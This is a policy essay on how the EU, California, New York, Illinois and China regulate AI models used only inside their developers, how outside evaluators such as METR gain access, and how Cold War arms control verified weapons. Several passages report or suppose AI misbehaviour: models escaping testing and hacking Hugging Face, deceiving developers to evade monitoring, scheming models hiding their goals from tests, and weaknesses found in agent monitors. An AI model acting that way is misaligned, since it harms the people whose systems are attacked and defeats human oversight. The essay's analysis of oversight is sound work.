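The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Most of its duties start when a developer places a model on the EU market, but the duty to notify the European Commission can start earlier. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", or risk to society at large, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after it becomes clear that it will. Developers plan their use of chips well ahead, so they usually know before training ends that a model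 will cross the threshold. The Commission depends on developers to report their training compute honestly, though outside estimates could expose a gross understatement.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of these models can comply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Commission receives a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life, including any time before release.

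According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), the detailed report must also describe how the company uses the model to build or test other models, and outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

### Does EU law cover a model that only its developer uses?

The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo, who co-wrote Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, sets out the arguments on both sides and favours the view that the Act does cover it.

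The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that make it useful. It applies to anyone who puts a system into service in the EU, which by its definition includes supplying a system "for own use". For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the law, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do research, so most useful internal models would meet this test. Commission guidelines also give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

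There are several arguments against coverage:

- The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
- Recital 97 lifts the duties from a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development.
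- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo considers the research exemptions narrow, because another recital separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions, with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By this analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be exempt, but using a model to make the company's training chips more efficient would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN.

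The argument that the Act covers internal models is plausible but depends heavily on a recital. As Pistillo notes, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article on scope does not mention putting models into service. A developer could also argue that its research is a purely internal process. Regulators could reply that research on the next model is essential to a product, because the company intends to sell that model. Kwon and Casper read the Act much as Pistillo does, but they rely on an earlier version of the same analysis, so their agreement adds little support.

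Pistillo argues that the Act could apply even if a company kept an internal model and all its users in California, as long as the company's staff in Europe used the model's output. This argument also remains untested.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

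A company becomes subject to the law when it starts a large training run, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but it describes procedures and does not have to mention any particular model. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

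Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

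A model can go from first internal use to release within three months. A developer could start using a model internally just after sending one summary and release it before the next is due, so officials might not learn about it before customers do.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose weights were stolen by a foreign government might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

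New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kwon and Casper find that its rules on frameworks, release reports and internal use are nearly identical to California's, but the act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Officials will learn from registration which companies to question, but not which models those companies have.

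Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that registration and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. The signed law also requires regular internal-use summaries and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

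The main addition is an annual audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final act, an independent auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety must check whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed would let auditors read unredacted documents, but the company could make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

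An auditor with this access could discover that a company had skipped a risk assessment it promised in its framework. But the audit tests compliance, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass even if no one outside the company had examined its models.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can ask about the source, size and type of the training data. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese developer could use a powerful model internally for years without filing anything under these rules.

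### Which duties reach a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP?

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so California's disclosure rules for models below that level matter in practice. The table applies the text of SB 53 to such a model. The requirements depend partly on whether the developer has also trained a larger model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Developer has also trained a model above 10^26 | All the developer's models are below 10^26 |
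|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Need not cover the smaller model | No duty |
| Public report at release | No duty for the smaller model | No duty |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No duty for the smaller model | No duty |
| Incident reports | Encouraged but not required | No duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers risks from the smaller model | None under SB 53 |

Only the law's whistleblower protection covers the smaller model, because that part of the law refers to "foundation models", which can be any size. The protection applies only if the developer has started training at least one model above the threshold. The whistleblower section in the Senate version of the Illinois act is limited to frontier models, so it would not cover risks from a smaller model.

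In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below SB 53's threshold. If Nesov is right, the law did not require the system cards that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

In August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied solely on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs.

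Lowering the threshold in the definition of a frontier model might not have been enough. If the hack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would count as a critical safety incident only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. California would also need to change the definition of an incident.

### Proposals to change the threshold

McCandlish says Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, though it now prefers the EU's figure of 10^25. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures.

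Legislators could lower the threshold while keeping California's revenue test, which already spares smaller companies the most demanding duties. This would address the main objection to a lower threshold, which is that it would burden small companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this argument in October against a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The number of models affected is growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

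SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. This is difficult with any compute threshold, because outside estimates of the compute used to train closed models are so imprecise. But a compute threshold does let a developer work out before training whether the law will apply, which the department must also consider.

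California legislators introduced several new bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would regulate development itself.

### Should the law regulate development or products?

Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited their structure from product law, which assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers using it. AI used inside the company that develops it does not fit this pattern. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it may have nothing to report until the next quarterly summary.

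The California and New York laws call for a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Regulators can't ask for documents about a model unless they know it exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before they can sell a drug.

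Rules that start at release have practical advantages. A release has a public date, whereas a model may move from experiment to everyday internal use without a clear moment of deployment. Regulators can also check compliance more easily, because they can compare the company's report with the model itself. Most experiments never become products, so requiring companies to report them all would take up researchers' time, spread trade secrets and give officials more reports than they could read. Kwon and Casper accept that rules on internal use could discourage valuable research if legislators define their scope badly.

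These advantages are persuasive for harms that reach people through a product, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, but they do not help with harms that can happen before release, such as theft of a model's weights.

A law could instead apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would follow the risk closely, but regulators would depend on the company's own account of how it uses the model. As an alternative, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties apply once the total computing a company has used to run a model passes a set limit. They consider this easier to verify but less closely related to danger.

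California's SB 27 would go further and restrict internal use directly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. For a set period after finishing a model, such a company could test it and sell it to customers but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. Customers might therefore have the model before the company's researchers could use it this way, the reverse of current practice. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

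### Whistleblowers

Framework documents, quarterly summaries and incident reports come from the company. An employee who has seen the test results or monitoring logs can tell officials what they contain without the company's permission, so whistleblowing is one of the few sources of evidence about internal models that do not depend on company reports.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made the report.

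An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper.

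The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while running a training job may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Legislators removed protection for contractors when they amended the bill. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an independent researcher.

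A whistleblower can alert the Attorney General to a model that regulators did not know existed and identify the documents to demand. Whistleblowers can also expose false company reports. If a quarterly summary describes an internal model as closely monitored and an employee produces logs showing that it was not, the state may have grounds to penalize the company for a misleading statement. A whistleblower's account is not proof, however, because the employee may have misunderstood the evidence or seen only part of it.

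The public will see little of this evidence, because employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

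## What do outside evaluators learn when a company lets them in?

Since 2025, some AI developers have let outside evaluators read confidential risk reports, question staff and study internal data, and the evaluators have then published their conclusions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. These evaluators see far more than the public does, but the companies can still limit how much of the evidence the evaluators share.

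### How has access grown?

Early outside testing concentrated on models that were about to go on sale. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving people and attacking computer systems. METR, one of the testers, removed some material before publishing, including details of an "assurance checklist" and long extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the removals did not affect the conclusions. He considered it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR did not intend the evaluation as formal oversight.

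In October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's argument about risk as well as its models. Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that help cause a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer who has both can judge whether the redacted passages matter.

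In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later listed the evidence for that review, which included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, also records three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which outsiders tested the systems that monitor internal AI agents and found weaknesses at both companies.

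The older arrangements overlapped with the new ones. On October 20, 2026, while METR staff were already working inside Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a much lighter exercise. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could redact any part of their review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, readers could not assume that a harsher review would have been published.

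### What can embedded evaluators see and publish?

Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that they check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, however, while Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

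Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on October 15. Six METR staff would receive employee-like access, and Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. Evaluators would see information the company considered too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

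In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed on a scope of work with each. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay matters more for an internal model than for a product, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report appears.

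How much a company can redact depends on how the parties define confidential information. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR gave the company the right to redact any non-public information. An embedded evaluator is there to learn non-public information, so this right could cover nearly everything of interest. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

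METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. In August, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research similarly bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it.

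### What did companies promise the White House?

An agreement between the US government and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also involves outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

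| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

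A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before its auditor had examined anything. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments covers publishing their findings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that missed a date would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord.

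The accord could still widen access considerably, because it includes companies that have said less about outside evaluators than Anthropic and OpenAI. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but they will learn much more from the auditor's access and right to publish.

### A weak argument for a plausible conclusion

An evaluator can contribute by reading a company's argument closely, as METR did in a May 2026 review. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR studied that part of the report along with non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

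Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that people have trouble answering similar questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which can matter in a small survey.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A company might then develop dangerous models much sooner than it expected, even though people still had to do some of the research.

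Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them.

That extra evidence was available because customers and independent testers could use the model. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal, METR would have had no public experience to make up for the weak survey, and would have needed to test the model privately or withhold its agreement.

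METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published both its original review and a version updated for the expected changes. It recommended the original, which shows readers what Anthropic first presented as sufficient. Readers can follow METR's objections to the argument but cannot examine the non-public material.

### Looking inside four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise examined misalignment risk, the danger that AI agents doing the companies' own work would pursue aims their developers did not intend. Most of METR's other work with inside access covered one company at a time.

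Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. Evaluators can check this text for signs of deception that don't appear in the final answer, although it may leave out things that influenced the model.

The exercise showed that four competitors were willing to give METR access to their strongest internal models in the same month. METR could choose its own questions and examine all four companies' models, whereas someone reading the companies' separate reports would have to compare models that each company had tested in its own way and at a time of its choosing.

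METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers therefore know that METR did not rely on decisive evidence that it left out without telling them. But they cannot question the internal models or read the complete chains of thought, so they have to trust METR's interpretation of both.

The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, so it excluded any model that a company finished later. By the time METR published its report, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. Regular assessments would deal with this problem better than a single very thorough one, if companies kept agreeing to them.

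### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The most extensive access so far went to the METR team that studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of work for one person.

METR's evaluators had data that no outsider could have estimated from products or power lines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. The evaluators also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly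 Redacted*, considers these dates some of the most useful information in the assessment because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as the products.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, though it provided more than METR had expected. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores for them.

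METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks, and several calculations and judgements lie behind it:

| Basis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's capability scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
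| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the second row mainly reflects different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these fit the data about equally well. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

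The internal data made the most difference to the question of whether Anthropic's progress had lastingly accelerated, which outsiders could not settle. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the company's rate of progress. The newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Readers can now see part of this evidence in the scores Kaplan published in December.

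The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. METR's figure of 80% for AI's contribution is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster work may not speed up progress by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for chips, and all ten may fail.

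METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This may be the most important omission for a reader who wants to know what will happen next. Without the analysis, readers can't tell whether METR studied the question in detail and found no bottleneck, or whether its results were inconclusive.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, and some were hard even to describe without revealing the secrets they protected. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with access to the same records might therefore have reached a different answer.

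A British parliamentary committee questioned the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was too commercially sensitive for the company to provide the unredacted report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. That agreement is weak support for the conclusions, since Anthropic supplied the data and has been arguing publicly that AI is accelerating and the industry should slow down.

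### Can evaluators test what a company has claimed?

Apollo Research proposes that frontier developers should let third parties either examine their training runs or verify the developers' own safety claims. To verify a claim, an evaluator works out what evidence would contradict it and asks the company for that evidence.

If a company claims that it never rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, an evaluator can't confirm this by testing the finished model, even if the model usually admits mistakes. The evaluator would need to see the tasks the model was trained on and the rewards it received. Apollo's proposed assessments would cover both, along with intermediate versions of the model and the developer's response to any warning signs during training.

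Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. A model that hides its goals may behave well in those tests, but earlier versions may have shown the behaviour before the model learned to conceal it. Apollo plans to test earlier versions in future, so no public results yet support its argument.

METR has tested one company statement against internal evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor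 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Although the public statement was not shown to be false, it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had, which nobody could have discovered by testing Claude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

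In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the underlying evidence to be public, because opaque expert judgements are a poor basis for safety standards.

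Her objection is stronger for some claims than for others. One trusted evaluator with access to the records could check whether a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and the public would lose little by seeing only the answer. But a judgment that catastrophic risk is low depends on how the evaluator weighs incomplete evidence, so the public would lose much more by seeing only the verdict without the evidence.

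### How far should readers trust the arrangement?

Companies choose their evaluators, agree on the scope with them and can turn down requests. A company that expected a damaging report could offer less access next time or pick a friendlier reviewer. So far, companies have had fairly little to lose by cooperating because their models have posed low risk. A company with evidence that its best model was dangerous would have much more to lose, and nobody has yet seen how well these agreements would work in that situation.

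Legal duties, such as the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would reduce this dependence on consent. A legislature could also demand particular documents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should see METR's full report. Officials who received material in confidence could double-check METR's reading of the evidence without publishing Anthropic's methods, but they would need enough expertise to interpret it.

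Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access. METR can refuse payment and still depend on companies for access it cannot get elsewhere, since its reputation rests partly on having seen what others have not. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have all provided access and tokens. Its published record gives some reassurance. In May it called Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the evidence changed their minds.

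The size of the teams is harder to defend, because two and a half people cannot follow everything that happens in a large company over eleven weeks. They depend on staff to tell them which records exist and which figures are misleading. Amodei's proposal for continuing access would help, because evaluators who stay for years learn where to look. But they may come to share the assumptions of the staff they work beside.

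OpenAI's choice of four assessors partly addresses both problems. If their scopes overlap, they can compare findings, and a company would find it harder to punish four assessors for critical reports than one. If each examines a separate area, the company gets broader coverage, but readers still have only one opinion on each question. Even assessors who agree may be working from the same incomplete records.

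More evaluators also means more people who could leak or lose secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An embedded evaluator would be an attractive target for anyone seeking a developer's methods, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what information leaves the company.

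METR has the right to disclose redactions, which keeps readers from mistaking an edited report for a complete one. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, though, and METR says the redactions in its November assessment left them relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

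## How did arms control handle weapons that could be seen and research that could not?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators in, but rival states rarely give each other such access. The United States and the Soviet Union still limited some of their weapons during the Cold War, mostly through treaties on things each could observe from outside. These treaties usually did not restrict research. The one major treaty that banned the development of a whole class of weapons included no way to check compliance.

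### Counting launchers from space

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. Under Article I, neither side could start building more fixed launchers on land after July 1, 1972. The agreement did not limit the missiles themselves, because satellites could photograph silos but could not count missiles in a factory or warehouse.

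The agreement relied on "national technical means of verification", a diplomatic term for satellites and other instruments that a state operates without the other side's help. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. A government could therefore breach the agreement by roofing over its silos, even if nobody knew what was underneath.

Launchers were an imperfect measure of nuclear strength. A silo counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or three. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

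An earlier attempt failed in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with inspections and the Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that better satellites made an agreement possible by 1972 because the United States no longer needed inspectors.

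*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more credit to a change in the rockets than to better satellites. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show what it was for. By 1971 the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, because satellites had to be good enough to find a silo, but a silo indicated a weapon only because space probes were not launched from silos. The outside of a data centre gives no such clue to what its chips are doing.

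### When does research become "development"?

The other agreement of May 1972 was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. In Article V, each side agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side could use satellites to look for deployment and most tests, but not for the early stages of development, which take place on paper and in laboratories.

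Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate that year that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard" model (a rough working version) left the laboratory for field testing. Earlier work, including laboratory tests, remained legal. Smith said an important reason for this definition was that national technical means would have trouble verifying the earlier stages. He also said the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way, but the two governments never wrote the definition into the treaty.

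The legal limit was thus set roughly at the point where outsiders could begin to see evidence of the work. A government could spend years working on the lasers or sensors for a space weapon before it had to stop.

The boundary was challenged after March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. On October 6, 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", such as lasers. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) describes the uproar that followed. On October 14, Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said the programme would keep to the stricter one.

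The dispute was over the definition in Article II, which describes an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only those kinds of equipment, so Article V did not apply to lasers. In his view, the only limit on new technologies came from a supplement, Agreed Statement D, which required the two sides to discuss specific limits before deploying such technologies. On this reading, developing and testing a laser in space would be legal.

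Senator Sam Nunn and several of the treaty's negotiators replied that the list described the equipment of 1972, and that the definition covered anything that did the same job. Harbour agrees, with good reason. The word "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were complete. Agreed Statement D also refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would not count as ABM systems under Sofaer's definition.

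The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, complained that under the strict reading scientists could not realistically test devices in space for tracking enemy missiles. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the strict reading. The treaty left researchers free to study space weapons but blocked tests in space, a visible step they would eventually need to take. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew, after giving notice in December 2001.

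### The Soviet attempt to ban research

When arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on space weapons that extended to scientific research. CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) records that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already conceded that a ban on preparing papers inside a laboratory would be hard to verify. But he noted that testing areas were usually next door, and suggested starting with those.

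Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later said the ban would not apply to fundamental science. He wanted to stop work under military contracts once it reached the stage of models and outdoor tests. He argued that if satellites could read car number plates, they could monitor those tests. He also thought that stopping a weapon at this stage would remove any interest in the later stages.

By the summer of 1986, the Soviet negotiators had dropped the words "scientific research". They now wanted to ban the building of mockups and test models of space-based defences, inside or outside laboratories, and to let each side visit the other's laboratories to check. The United States had offered mutual visits the previous autumn, under the name "open labs", so that each side could better understand the other's research. Gorbachev would agree to visits only to verify a ban, which the United States did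 not want.

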